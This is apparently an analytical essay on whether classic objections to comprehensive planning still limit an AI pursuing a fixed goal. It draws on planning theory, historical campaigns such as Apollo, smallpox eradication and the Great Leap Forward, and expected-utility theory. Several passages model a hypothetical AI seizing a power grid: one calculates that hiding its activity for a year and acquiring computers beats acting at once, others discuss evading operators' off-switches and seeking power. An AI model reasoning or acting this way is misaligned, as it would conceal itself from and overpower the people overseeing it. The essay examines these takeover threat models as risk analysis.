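Rittel and Webber asked whether poverty means low income. If it does, the cause might be a weak economy or a lack of skills, and a lack of skills might come from bad schools or bad health. They concluded that finding the cause of a problem amounts to finding its solution, so a planner cannot write down the whole problem before starting to solve it. What should count as poverty is partly a question about values, and a fixed goal answers it. But a planner whose goal is to raise the incomes of the poorest tenth of the population still doesn't know whether to begin with schools, clinics or the economy, and most of the example is about this uncertainty.

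Rittel and Webber did not appeal to values when they argued that planning problems have no stopping rule, although "good enough" sounds like a value judgment. Their reasons were that nobody can say when they understand a problem sufficiently, and that chains of cause and effect have no end. They added that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, which are external to the problem. A fixed goal helps a little here, because the harm from delay can be measured on the same scale as everything else. If each month of delay adds a million minutes of travel in the city, another month of study is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more than that. The planner still has to guess what the study will find before doing it.

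The idea that each problem is a symptom of another depends on Rittel and Webber's definition of a problem as a gap between how things are and how they ought to be. Street crime might be a symptom of poverty, wealth, permissiveness or general moral decay, and in their view logic cannot determine the level at which to deal with it. A planner who only wants fewer street crimes does not need to decide whether permissiveness is bad in itself, only whether reducing it would prevent more crimes than hiring police would. That question has an answer, though it could be very hard to find.

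Rittel and Webber illustrated the problem of rival explanations with a city that blames crime on a shortage of police and hires more. Arrests rise, but so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the national economy. Supporters of the hiring can say that crime would otherwise have risen faster, or that it is too soon to tell. Rittel and Webber thought people choose the explanation that best fits their intentions. A planner who wants less crime and has no attachment to the police budget should be less tempted to do this, because a false explanation leads to worse results. But nobody can rerun those years without the extra officers, so the evidence may fit several explanations equally well.

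The last property, that the planner has no right to be wrong, comes from a contrast with science. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists put forward hypotheses for others to refute, and nobody blames a scientist whose hypothesis fails. Planners, however, are liable for what they do to people. This responsibility is moral, so it will not move an agent that cares only about its own goal. Mistakes may still put that goal at serious risk. For example, if operators notice an AI system trying to take over a power grid, they may shut it down before it can try again.

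### Knowledge, values and the right to decide

Other writers' accounts of what makes problems wicked can serve as a check on these verdicts. Levine's *can AI solve "wicked problems"?* attributes wickedness to the difficulty of getting knowledge, the need for moral choices, and the question of who has the right to decide. When Levine asked ChatGPT whether AI could resolve wicked problems, the response was that AI can optimise for values but cannot legitimately choose them.

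That answer concerns an AI that people consult about what their society should do. An AI with its own fixed goal doesn't have to choose its values or get anyone's permission to hold them, so moral choice and legitimacy aren't obstacles for it. Only the difficulty of knowledge remains. Levine wondered whether a massive language model could reduce that too, by modelling a wide swath of society.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, adapted a scheme by Hisschemöller and Hoppe that classifies problems by how well people understand the causes and how far they agree about objectives. Orienting a wind farm's turbines to get the most energy scores high on both. People broadly agree on the aim of restoring a coral reef but understand the dynamics poorly. The cameras that help rangers catch poachers work, but people disagree about them because they also record those who live nearby. AI-driven precision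 agriculture scores low on both. Giving the planner a fixed goal removes only the disagreement about objectives. The cameras would then become a problem like the wind farm, while precision agriculture would become one like the coral reef, which is still hard because the causes are poorly understood.

Pérez-Ortiz reports that poachers change their behavior when detection improves, and that conservationists who use surveillance can lose the trust of local communities, whose cooperation they need. Even a planner who cared only about the number of animals killed and predicted both reactions perfectly would have to deal with them. Opposition is therefore a separate limit on planning, and it can remain even when the planner has complete knowledge and a fixed goal.

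Pérez-Ortiz then listed twelve ways in which wicked problems violate the usual assumptions of machine learning. Two of them, unstable objectives and incompatible ones, come mainly from disagreement about values. Seven come mainly from poor knowledge, including tipping points and past data that poorly represent the future. The other three, including the lack of any safe way to learn by trial and error, come from both. The list is meant for people who build AI systems, so it may give more space to technical difficulties than a political scientist's would. Still, the proportions are close to those in the table above.

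### Lindblom's reasons

Lindblom grouped his reasons under complexity and the special problems of values. One of his points about values was that officials cannot infer the public's objectives from an election result. If the candidates disagreed about several issues, including foreign policy, nobody knows how many of the winner's voters supported the winner's foreign policy. Most budget choices never come up in a campaign. Citizens also do not agree that the majority should always decide. On some American policies, for example, only farmers in particular categories had a vote. These problems do not affect a planner who doesn't take objectives from the public.

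Lindblom also observed that one person's means can be another person's end. Some people want lower taxes for their own sake, while others want them only as a way to reach full employment. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, a university summary of the 1959 article, gives the example of highways and mass transit. Both are ways to reduce congestion, but many of the people involved want one or the other for its own sake. With a single goal, everything else is only a means, so this difficulty also disappears.

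An official would have difficulty ranking their own values even if nobody else disagreed with them. Lindblom compared such an official to a car buyer who wants speed, status and novelty, discovers while shopping that beauty matters too, and could hardly describe these preferences except by pointing to the car they chose. A fixed goal removes this difficulty by definition. That is a large assumption, since Lindblom thought decision-makers learn what they value from living with the results of their choices. Whether a real AI system would have a more settled goal is a separate question.

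Lindblom's points about complexity mostly hold even when the planner's goal is fixed. The federal budget document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings, and Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could understand it well enough to make all the comparisons a comprehensive review requires. He thought some problems were so far beyond human intellect and information that flipping a coin would be more rational than attempting a reasoned solution. He quoted Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, who said that simple models could capture most of what matters in controlling traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but only an almost trivial part of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision. Knowing exactly what one wants from the foreign policy would not help the models capture much more.

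Some of the complexity of planning comes from values, so a fixed goal would reduce it a little. A planner with a fixed goal can skip what Lindblom called the "prodigious inquiry" into what members of society value, and the calculations that follow it.

Complexity also involves values when a planner divides the work among other people. Lindblom noted that subordinates often misrepresent facts to their superiors, sometimes on purpose, and that each subdivision develops its own goals. A planner's fixed goal does nothing to prevent this unless all the subordinates share it.

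Poor theory also remains a problem. In *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012), another reposted part of the 1959 article, Lindblom argued that administrators know something about small changes because these resemble past and present policies, while the consequences of large departures are typically unpredictable. He also argued that large departures could be ignored because American parties agree on fundamentals and differ on relatively small points, so radical proposals have no chance. A planner who needs votes in Congress faces this political obstacle even with a fixed goal. A planner who doesn't need those votes can take radical proposals seriously, but still can't predict their effects.

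Lindblom's argument for incrementalism also relied on "watchdogs", his word in *Relevance as Well as Realism* for groups that speak up for a neglected value, as the toll-road authorities did in his highway example. The argument depends on there being many values to protect, so an agent with one goal has no use for it. But the watchdogs would still try to stop an agent that threatened what they protect. He thought groups can more easily anticipate one another's moves, and correct the damage, when the moves are small.

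How much weight each half of his case deserves is partly an empirical question. Pal, in *Assessing incrementalism*, identified five assumptions beneath the theory, the first being that rationality is limited and human cognition weak. Bendor (2015) concluded in *Incrementalism* that the evidence for both halves has grown stronger since 1959. Anyone who attributes all the failures of comprehensive planning to just one half would therefore have to set aside a good deal of evidence for the other.

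Bendor was less sure about the method Lindblom recommended. Incrementalism has almost disappeared as a single coherent strategy, but its main components are flourishing, especially in fields such as computer science and operations research. The components are local search (considering only options close to the current one), iterative adaptation (trying something, seeing the result and adjusting), and the use of many minds. People often combine them with optimisation, which belongs to the comprehensive method.

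A program that plans delivery routes might start with any route, make whichever swap of two stops shortens it most, and repeat until no swap helps. Nobody disagrees about the goal, which is the shortest route. The program takes small steps because there are too many routes to compare them all. So incremental methods can be useful even when values don't conflict, and an agent with a fixed goal might use them for the same reason.

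### When small improvements block larger ones

The delivery program stops when every single swap would make the route longer, even if a completely different route would be shorter. Rittel and Webber made a similar objection to incrementalism in politics, arguing that a small step may deal with a problem at too low a level, and that its success can then make the larger problem harder to solve. In their example of the computerised office, the new system also gives power to whoever controls the information, and those people may resist later changes. They also thought people tend to see problems at a level below their own, so a police chief asked what is wrong with the police is likely to ask for better hardware.

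The minute-counting planner can fall into the same trap, even with a perfectly clear goal. Suppose the average trip takes 40 minutes. Adding a lane to the main road would cut it to 36, and a second lane would cut it to 34. A railway started now would eventually cut it to 28, but digging up the streets to build it would make trips longer in the meantime. A planner who accepts only immediate improvements adds the two lanes. People then move out along the wider road to places no railway could serve, and the average stays at 34.

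Rittel and Webber advised settling a problem at as high a level as possible, though they admitted that acting becomes harder at higher levels. Incrementalists also rely on correcting mistakes, but Rittel and Webber held that every attempt to reverse a decision creates a new set of wicked problems. So the limits that remain when the goal is fixed are reasons to doubt comprehensive plans, but they don't always favour small steps. The second premise treats the case against comprehensive plans and the case for small steps as the same, when they only partly overlap.

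### How much of the case goes

A fixed goal removes only two of the ten properties, one of which returns as a practical risk, and parts of three more. But this count is misleading because the properties overlap. Rittel and Webber derived the lack of a stopping rule partly from the lack of a definitive formulation, and they traced the difficulty of choosing between rival explanations to each problem's uniqueness and the impossibility of experiments. Ignorance about causes therefore appears in the list several times under different names.

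Rittel and Webber also didn't think their ten properties covered everything. After the tenth, they wrote that planners, who already face ambiguous webs of causes, face a "still further set of dilemmas" because the public holds contradictory values. Two of these dilemmas concern the social good and equity. Pesch and Vermaas thought these two mattered more than the ten properties, and Rittel and Webber were inclined to think they might be the most wicked conditions of all. Neither dilemma arises for an agent that isn't trying to be good for society or fair to anyone.

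The part of the case against planning that would apply even to a planner who knew everything therefore doesn't apply to an AI pursuing its own fixed goal. Better forecasts and greater intelligence could reduce most of the remaining difficulties, although opponents might still be strong enough to win. How far those difficulties would hold back an AI depends on its abilities and those of its opponents. The second premise is right if "much" means the part of the case that no amount of knowledge could overcome, but exaggerated if it means most of the reasons why large plans fail.

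## What planning for a single end has achieved and where it has failed

Governments have sometimes given a group of planners one clear goal and almost everything they asked for. None of these planners was as single-minded as the planner who counts minutes of travel, but their records give some idea of how much trouble remains when the people in charge agree on what they want.

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek distinguished planning for a single end from planning an economy. A general has "only one supreme goal" during a campaign and can devote everything under his command to it. An economic planner, however, has to decide whose needs come first without an agreed ethical code.

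### Crusoe's wood and the price of steel

In *Engineers and Planners*, Hayek described the engineer's position as similar to a general's. An engineer usually has a single end, a definite supply of resources and control over everyone working towards that end, and can therefore work out the whole job in a blueprint before anyone starts.

Hayek thought this independence was partly a delusion. An engineer designing a bridge looks up the price of steel and chooses between a heavy design and a light one. The price reflects how much steel the mills can make and how badly other people want it for ships and cars, but the engineer doesn't need to know any of that. In Hayek's view, central economic planning applies the engineer's method to a whole society, so the planner would need to know everything that prices normally let an engineer ignore. He also complained that engineers tend to treat a technical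 maximum, such as the most power from a given amount of fuel, as an ideal. A machine that achieves it may make sense only if capital is unlimited.

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the economist Lionel Robbins (1932) distinguished problems of technique, which have one end and many means, from problems of economy, which have many ends and many means. He credited the distinction to Hans Mayer. To illustrate it, Robbins imagined Robinson Crusoe with a limited stock of wood that he cannot replace. If Crusoe wants the wood only for a fire, he only needs to know how to make fires. If he also wants a fence round his cabin, he has to decide how much wood should go to each, and he can't work that out just from knowing how to build fires and fences.

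A single end can turn the second kind of problem into the first. Suppose Crusoe wants only to stay alive until a ship comes. The fire and the fence are then both means to survival, and there is a best way to divide the wood between them. To find it, he would have to know how cold the winter will be and whether anything on the island is likely to attack him. So a planner with one end may still face a hard allocation problem and need a great deal of information to solve it. When Robbins's colleague Edwin Cannan called the political economy of war a contradiction in terms, Robbins replied that the organisers of a modern war could probably not do without economics.

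The financial economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that every organisation needs a single objective to act purposefully, because nobody can maximise in more than one dimension. For example, a firm that cuts its prices far enough will gain market share and lose profit. If its owners tell the manager to maximise both, the manager has no way to choose a price, and the owners have no way to tell whether the manager chose well. Jensen wanted firms to maximise their total market value, and claimed that this also maximises social welfare if there are no monopolies and no side effects on other people.

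The logical point is right about maximising, but a single objective can include many things as long as somebody has fixed the rate at which one trades against another. A firm could count each serious accident as equal to a million pounds of lost profit and maximise the total. The benevolent planner lacks such rates because people disagree about them. People can also act with a purpose without maximising. A manager who keeps profits above one level and accidents below another does so, and is closer to Lindblom's administrator than to Jensen's.

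### Why the moon was easier than the ghetto

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put people on the moon could not provide safety, health and good schooling to so many of its citizens. He put much of the difference down to know-how, according to *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by the economist Mariana Mazzucato. The moon programme could build on technology that already worked, and it required nothing from the general population except money. Those involved also mostly agreed on what they wanted and could easily see what worked. Mazzucato wants governments to take Apollo as a model for dealing with problems such as climate change. The reviewer objected that even experts disagree about what is going on in such problems, let alone what to do about them.

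Some of this difference comes from values, since people disagree about what a good city would be like, but much of it doesn't. Nearly everybody wants children to learn to read, yet Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, doubted that schools had become much better at educating children over the previous century. He argued that know-how advances fastest where people can run well-defined experiments and get clear, reliable feedback. A teaching method that works in an experimental school often fails elsewhere, because nobody can describe exactly what the first teachers did and the other children in the room affect the result. The method's lasting effects may also take years to appear.

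Sailors learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins, and the discovery was useful at once because it is hard to make a serious mistake when drinking lime juice. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* describes a related essay in which Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson argued that research had done far more for childhood vaccination than for the teaching of reading.

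Medicine is a better test because its aim hardly varies. Nelson observed in 2002 that researchers had found cures for testicular cancer and Hodgkin's lymphoma but not for breast or prostate cancer, although everyone wants all four cured. Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, another review of Mazzucato, judged President Nixon's "war on cancer", which the government explicitly modelled on Apollo, a failure because cancer is not a single illness and scientists understood too little about how cells mutate. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2023), in *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, also examined the war on cancer, and their first general lesson was that missions cannot solve wicked problems. But cancer is wicked only in the loose sense of being complicated, since the people fighting it knew what they wanted and lacked only the means to achieve it.

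### Apollo

On 25 May 1961 John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The request took up 173 words of a 5,856-word speech, according to O'Reilly's *1962*. By then Americans had spent a total of about fifteen minutes in space. The programme cost about $25 billion and employed some 400,000 people at its peak, most of them through contractors. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the moon on 20 July 1969.

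Everybody at NASA had the same goal, and they still took more than a year to agree how to reach it. One plan was to send a single enormous rocket to the moon's surface and back. Another was to assemble the spacecraft in orbit around the earth. The third was to leave the main ship circling the moon while a small craft went down and came back up to meet it. This needed a much smaller rocket, but two spacecraft would have to find each other a quarter of a million miles from the earth, when nobody had yet managed this even in earth orbit. NASA chose the third plan in July 1962, and Kennedy's science adviser went on objecting for months. The question had a right answer, more or less, so calculations about weight and fuel could persuade people who had started on the other side.

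The goal also had two conditions that conflicted, a deadline and the crew's safe return. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA redesigned the cabin and didn't fly another crew until October 1968. Kennedy's goal did not specify how much delay a given reduction in risk was worth, so engineers and managers had to judge that as they went along. The Nation's *What Price Moondust?* (1969) reported that by that July the spacecraft had performed almost faultlessly in every test since the fire.

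NASA reached the moon mostly by small steps. It used the ten crewed Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 to practise, one at a time, the things a lunar mission would need. Several astronauts exhausted themselves trying to work outside the spacecraft, so NASA added handholds and trained the last crew under water, and on that flight the work went smoothly. Apollo 8 circled the moon in December 1968, Apollo 9 tested the landing craft close to the earth, and Apollo 10 took it to within about ten miles of the lunar surface without landing. This resembles the step-by-step method Lindblom described. But in 1963 NASA's managers decided to stop testing rockets stage by stage, and the first Saturn V, the rocket that would carry crews to the moon, flew successfully in 1967 with every stage live. If they had tested one stage at a time, they might well have missed the deadline.

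Kay gave three reasons for Apollo's success. The objective was specific and limited, the basic science was well understood, and political commitment was strong enough to make budget overruns almost irrelevant. Only the first is about having a clear goal.

People outside NASA disagreed about Apollo's purpose. *The New York Times* quoted Victoria Mares, who ran a poverty programme in Michigan and compared the government to a father who buys himself another set of electric trains while his children have no shoes. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead* recalls her remark and quotes Roy Wilkins, head of the civil rights organisation NAACP, who called the moon shot "a cause for shame". Logsdon, in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, expected the debate about the landing's significance to continue for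 some time. This disagreement didn't slow the programme. As long as Congress kept paying, NASA could proceed without persuading Wilkins or Mares that the money was well spent. In this respect Apollo supports the distinction between justifying a choice and carrying it out.

### Smallpox

In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) resolved to eradicate smallpox, but it made slow progress until it began an intensified programme in 1967. That year the disease infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people and killed about 2 million. Governments reported roughly 130,000 cases, so the planners knew of about one in a hundred.

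The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. India had been trying this since 1962 and still had epidemics. This was partly because the people whom vaccinators missed tended to live near one another, in slums and remote villages, so the virus could keep circulating among them even when national coverage was high.

In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, tried a different method because he did not have enough vaccine to cover the region around an outbreak. He and his colleagues used missionaries' radios to find out which villages had cases. They vaccinated people there, and then in the places where the infected families were likely to travel. The outbreak stopped although much of the population remained unvaccinated.

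Doctors came to call this surveillance and containment, and it suited the biology of smallpox. The virus lives only in humans, almost every victim has an obvious rash, and it usually passes between people in close contact. Vaccination can still protect someone a few days after exposure, so a health team that finds a patient early can stop the virus from spreading by surrounding the patient with immune people. This requires far fewer vaccinations than mass vaccination does. Vaccinating 80 per cent of a country of 100 million means reaching 80 million people. If the country has a thousand outbreaks and each requires 500 vaccinations, containment takes half a million.

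By 1970 the programme had cleared smallpox from West and Central Africa. India was harder, mainly because the programme lacked information about cases. Local health officials had often hidden them, since their superiors blamed them for outbreaks. In October 1973, teams searching village by village in two northern states found nearly 10,000 unreported cases. The programme repeated these searches, checked the searchers' work, and offered rewards to anyone who reported a case. India had its last case in 1975. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The intensified programme had cost about $300 million.

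Throughout these years the planners kept the same goal but replaced their main method. The new method began as one doctor's improvisation, spread because it worked, and changed from country to country. This process resembles incrementalism in everything except its treatment of values. The fixed goal even made it easier to correct the method, because an official in Delhi and a doctor in Nigeria could compare two methods by counting cases.

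The same organisation had begun a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, with an equally clear aim, but gave it up in 1969. Everyone still wanted to be rid of the disease, but mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, the insecticide on which the plan relied, and malaria causes no rash to show where it is.

### American war production in 1942

A month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt announced production targets for the next two years. He had raised some of them above what his advisers proposed. The table compares three of the targets with what American factories and shipyards delivered, in round figures.

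| | 1942 target | 1942 output | 1943 target | 1943 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 60,000 | 48,000 | 125,000 | 86,000 |
| Tanks | 45,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 29,500 |
| Merchant ships (million tons) | 6 | 8 | 10 | 19 |

This was an enormous amount of production, but the plan behind it could not have worked as written. Each service ordered what it thought it needed, and nobody had checked whether the economy could fill all the orders at once. Officials gave urgent contracts a priority rating, which entitled the factory to materials ahead of its rivals. Soon so many contracts had the top rating that it meant little, and officials invented higher ones. Shipyards ran short of steel, so in July 1942 the government cancelled a contract for 200 cargo ships at a yard that Andrew Higgins was building in New Orleans.

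Simon Kuznets, an economist at the War Production Board, had helped develop the national income accounts, which estimate everything a country produces. He and his colleagues used them to work out how much the United States could produce in 1943, subtracted what civilians would need, and compared the remainder with the military programme. The programme came to about $93 billion, and they thought a figure nearer $80 billion was feasible. Kuznets warned that aiming too high would reduce what the army received. If a planner has enough steel for 80 tanks and starts 100, he may end up with 100 hulls, some without engines, and no way to turn the surplus hulls back into steel.

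Brehon Somervell, the general in charge of army supply, wrote back that Kuznets's report should be hidden from thoughtful men. The board had a somewhat bad-tempered argument about it in October, and in November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion. The board also announced a new system that allotted steel, copper and aluminium to each agency and let the agency divide its share among its contracts.

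All these people wanted to win the war, so they weren't quarrelling over values in the usual sense. They still had Crusoe's problem, because landing craft, escort ships and synthetic rubber plants needed many of the same materials. The right division depended on how each would affect the war, which nobody could calculate, so the army and navy tended to treat their own orders as ends in themselves. Having one supreme goal, as Hayek's general does, helped the Joint Chiefs make the cuts, since each service could in principle accept a smaller order if that meant winning sooner. But they needed Kuznets to tell them that cuts were necessary, because the goal alone didn't show it.

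The planners also left much to private firms, which did most of the manufacturing for profit and worked out for themselves how to speed it up. Some shipyards cut the time to build a cargo ship from most of a year to a few weeks, largely by learning from one ship to the next. The Soviet mobilisation against Germany was much more centrally directed, and Kay regards it as the USSR's greatest achievement. War seems to suit planners, though it also makes people willing to accept shortages they would not accept in peacetime.

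### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China into an industrial society within about five years. Kay puts the deaths at 30 million or more, and other estimates run from about 15 million to well over 40 million. Famine caused almost all of the deaths.

In 1958 the Chinese government set out to double steel production in a year, from 5.35 million tons to 10.7 million. Tens of millions of people built small furnaces and melted down tools and cooking pots, and in the autumn they left crops in the fields to keep making steel. The government announced that it had passed the target, but about 3 million tons of the metal was useless.

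Grain targets did more harm, because officials had to report the harvest and their careers depended on the number. A provincial leader would promise a record crop, and a neighbouring one would promise more. County officials passed these promises down as quotas, then reported the results to their superiors as achievements. In 1958 the central government announced a harvest of 375 million tons, which it later cut to 200 million.

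The state based its share of the harvest on what officials reported. Suppose a village grew 100 tons of grain and its leaders claimed 200. If the state took 30 per cent of the reported harvest, it collected 60 tons and left the village 40. An honest report would have left 70. In 1957 the state took about a quarter of the country's grain. In 1959 the harvest fell by around 15 per cent, but the state took about two fifths of it and continued to export grain.

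False reports of enormous harvests also led officials to assume that villagers who had nothing to hand over were hiding grain. Early in 1959 the leadership launched a campaign to uncover concealed grain, and local officials beat people who had none. In July that year Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote to Mao criticising the Leap. Mao had him removed from office, along with others who had agreed with him. The policy then became more extreme, and the famine was at its worst in 1960.

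The Great Leap was a disaster even by Mao's own standards, so a bad goal doesn't fully explain its failure. He wanted China to be rich and strong, and the famine helped with neither. One fault was that the plan measured progress in tons of steel and grain, which people could produce, or merely report, without making China richer or stronger. The other was that Mao's subordinates had goals of their own, such as keeping their jobs and staying out of prison. A leader can know exactly what he wants and still head an organisation in which hardly anyone else wants the same thing.

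Kay says that the absence of honest feedback and the suppression of sceptics helped make the Great Leap Forward a catastrophe, and he thinks milder versions of both appear whenever politicians direct innovation. Concealment was also a problem in the smallpox programme, so its managers paid people to report bad news and sent outsiders to check. Somervell tried to suppress a report showing that his figures were impossible, but he couldn't dismiss its author. A NASA official could have exaggerated an engine's thrust, but the rocket's performance would have revealed this within minutes.

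### Willing helpers and well-chosen goals

These cases are a weak guide to what an AI could do with a fixed goal, because the successful planners had so much help. Hundreds of thousands of people built Apollo for wages, and many of them were proud of it. *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon* (Carton, 2018) examines how NASA's leaders made the work more meaningful to their staff, and notes that hearing about an organisation's ultimate aims sometimes leaves employees dispirited. The Soviet Union proposed smallpox eradication and donated a large share of the vaccine, the United States supplied money and doctors, and villagers told searchers where the sick people were. American firms and unions accepted government control for the length of the war because they also wanted to win it.

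Some of this cooperation was forced. In parts of India and Bangladesh, vaccinators broke into houses and held people down. They could do this because the police and most local people supported them, and because they needed villagers only as patients and informants. Mao's officials used force on a far larger scale and got obedience, but stopped getting accurate reports of the harvest. An AI acting against human interests might have no willing helpers among people who understood what it was doing. If it ruled through fear, it might be misled by false reports, as Mao was, unless it could measure things for itself.

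Another reason for caution is that the successful planners had some choice of goal. In April 1961, Kennedy asked his vice president whether there was any space programme in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Advisers told him that a moon landing offered a good chance, because it needed a much bigger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead would matter less. Kennedy chose the moon landing partly for that reason, and the WHO chose smallpox partly because there was a reliable vaccine against it. An agent with a fixed goal can't switch to an easier one, and its goal may be more like curing breast cancer than reaching the moon.

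## What a fixed goal settles for an agent and what it leaves open

Kennedy never told NASA how many months of delay a safer spacecraft would be worth, so its managers had to judge that for themselves. The third premise of the argument is that a fixed-goal agent has no gaps like this to fill, because its goal ranks every outcome it can bring about. Decision theorists have shown that ranking the outcomes isn't quite enough for a single number to represent an agent's preferences.

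### Four conditions on preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account in 1944. It deals with lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it puts four conditions on an agent's preferences between them. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), they are roughly these:

- Completeness: the agent's ranking of lotteries has no gaps.
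- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles like the one in the freeway votes.
- Continuity: if A, B and C run from worst to best, there is some probability p such that a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, provided that both lotteries give the same thing, C, the rest of the time.

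Some people reject continuity because they think they would not accept any chance of death for ten dollars. But they would probably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability: EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. In the encyclopedia's example, a person choosing a holiday destination likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam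 has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75.

For an agent like this, the final goal determines what every instrumental goal is worth. Suppose the AI system trying to take control of a country's power grid can move at once, with a 40% chance of success, and that success would be worth 100 units of utility and failure nothing. Or it can spend a year hiding its activity and buying computers, which raises its chance to 55% but reduces the value of success to 80 because it comes later. Waiting has the higher expected utility, 44 units compared with 40. If the year raised the chance to less than 50%, moving at once would be better. The system can weigh speed, secrecy and computing power against each other in this way without asking anyone how much each should count.

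A different goal would produce different rates, as an example from Tarsney's proof about power shows. There are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally will take the first option, because it can then rule out the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the others will take the second, because a 1/2 chance of getting it is better than 1/3. Neither option simply gives more power, but each agent knows which kind it wants.

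A fixed goal can make some power worth having without making total control worth the risk. Thorstad points out that pursuing some power is a much weaker tendency than pursuing total and permanent control over humanity.

### A clear choice that depends on a forecast

Suppose an agent has two plans. Plan X has a 30% chance of producing 100 units of whatever it wants, and plan Y has a 90% chance of producing 20. If either plan fails, it produces nothing. X is worth 30 units on average and Y is worth 18, so X is better. But suppose the agent has misjudged X, and its real chance of success is 15%. X is then worth only 15, and Y is better by 18 to 15. The choice has a right answer in both cases, and the agent gets it wrong in the second because of a bad forecast. (X is better whenever its chance is above 18%.)

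This calculation treats the units as utility. If they are paperclips instead, the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle the choice between X and Y. It ranks 100 paperclips above 20, and 20 above none, but it doesn't determine how much risk to take for the larger number. An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will choose X when its chance is 30%. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number will choose Y, because X is then worth 3 and Y about 4, even though both agents rank the outcomes the same way. So the third premise should require a fixed goal to rank gambles as well as outcomes. A utility function does this, but a goal stated in ordinary words may not.

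Better information can correct a forecast, and the agent can use its goal to calculate how much that information is worth. If the agent thinks X's chance is equally likely to be 30% or 15%, X is worth 22.5 on average, so the agent would choose it over Y, which is worth 18. If it could find out the true chance first, it would choose X half the time, for 30, and Y half the time, for 18, which averages 24. It should therefore give up as much as 1.5 units to find out. Tarsney mentions a theorem by I. J. Good that information never lowers the expected utility of an agent like this if getting it takes no resources, but getting information usually does take some.

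Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* describes choices under risk as those where the decision-maker knows the probabilities or thinks it suitable to act as if she did. Mountaineers, generals and AI systems are seldom in that position. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for agents who have to rely on their own beliefs. If their preferences meet his conditions, one can work out both a utility function and a set of probabilities from those preferences. The probabilities can be consistent but badly wrong. An AI could satisfy all of Savage's conditions and still assign only a 2% chance to its operators having a second off-switch, even though they installed one last week.

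### Preferences with gaps

Even a single agent's preferences can be incomplete. An AI might want both paperclips and stamps but have no rate for trading one against the other. It would have no preference between 100 paperclips and 100 stamps, and would still have none if offered 101 paperclips instead of 100. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a preferential gap. The councillor had the same problem with Direct and Outer. This limit is value-based because it arises only from the AI having two values with no common measure.

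A fixed-goal agent has no such gaps by definition, so this objection doesn't affect the third premise, but the premise may apply to fewer agents than it seems to. Many writers on AI safety have thought that any sufficiently capable agent would have complete preferences, because an agent without them could lose things it values for nothing. The councillor who kept accepting slightly worse freeway plans had this problem. Our AI might likewise swap 100 paperclips for 100 stamps, and then the stamps for 90 paperclips, because it has no preference between the items in either trade. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* uses these cases to defend all the conditions of expected utility theory as requirements of rationality.

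The forum post replies that the AI can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up 100 paperclips for the stamps, it refuses to trade the stamps for 90 paperclips. The policy never makes it act against its preferences, because it didn't prefer the 90 paperclips to the stamps. The proof assumes that the AI's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal version of this reply by Petersen and concludes that rational agents need not be expected-utility maximisers. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they can't establish those conditions without it.

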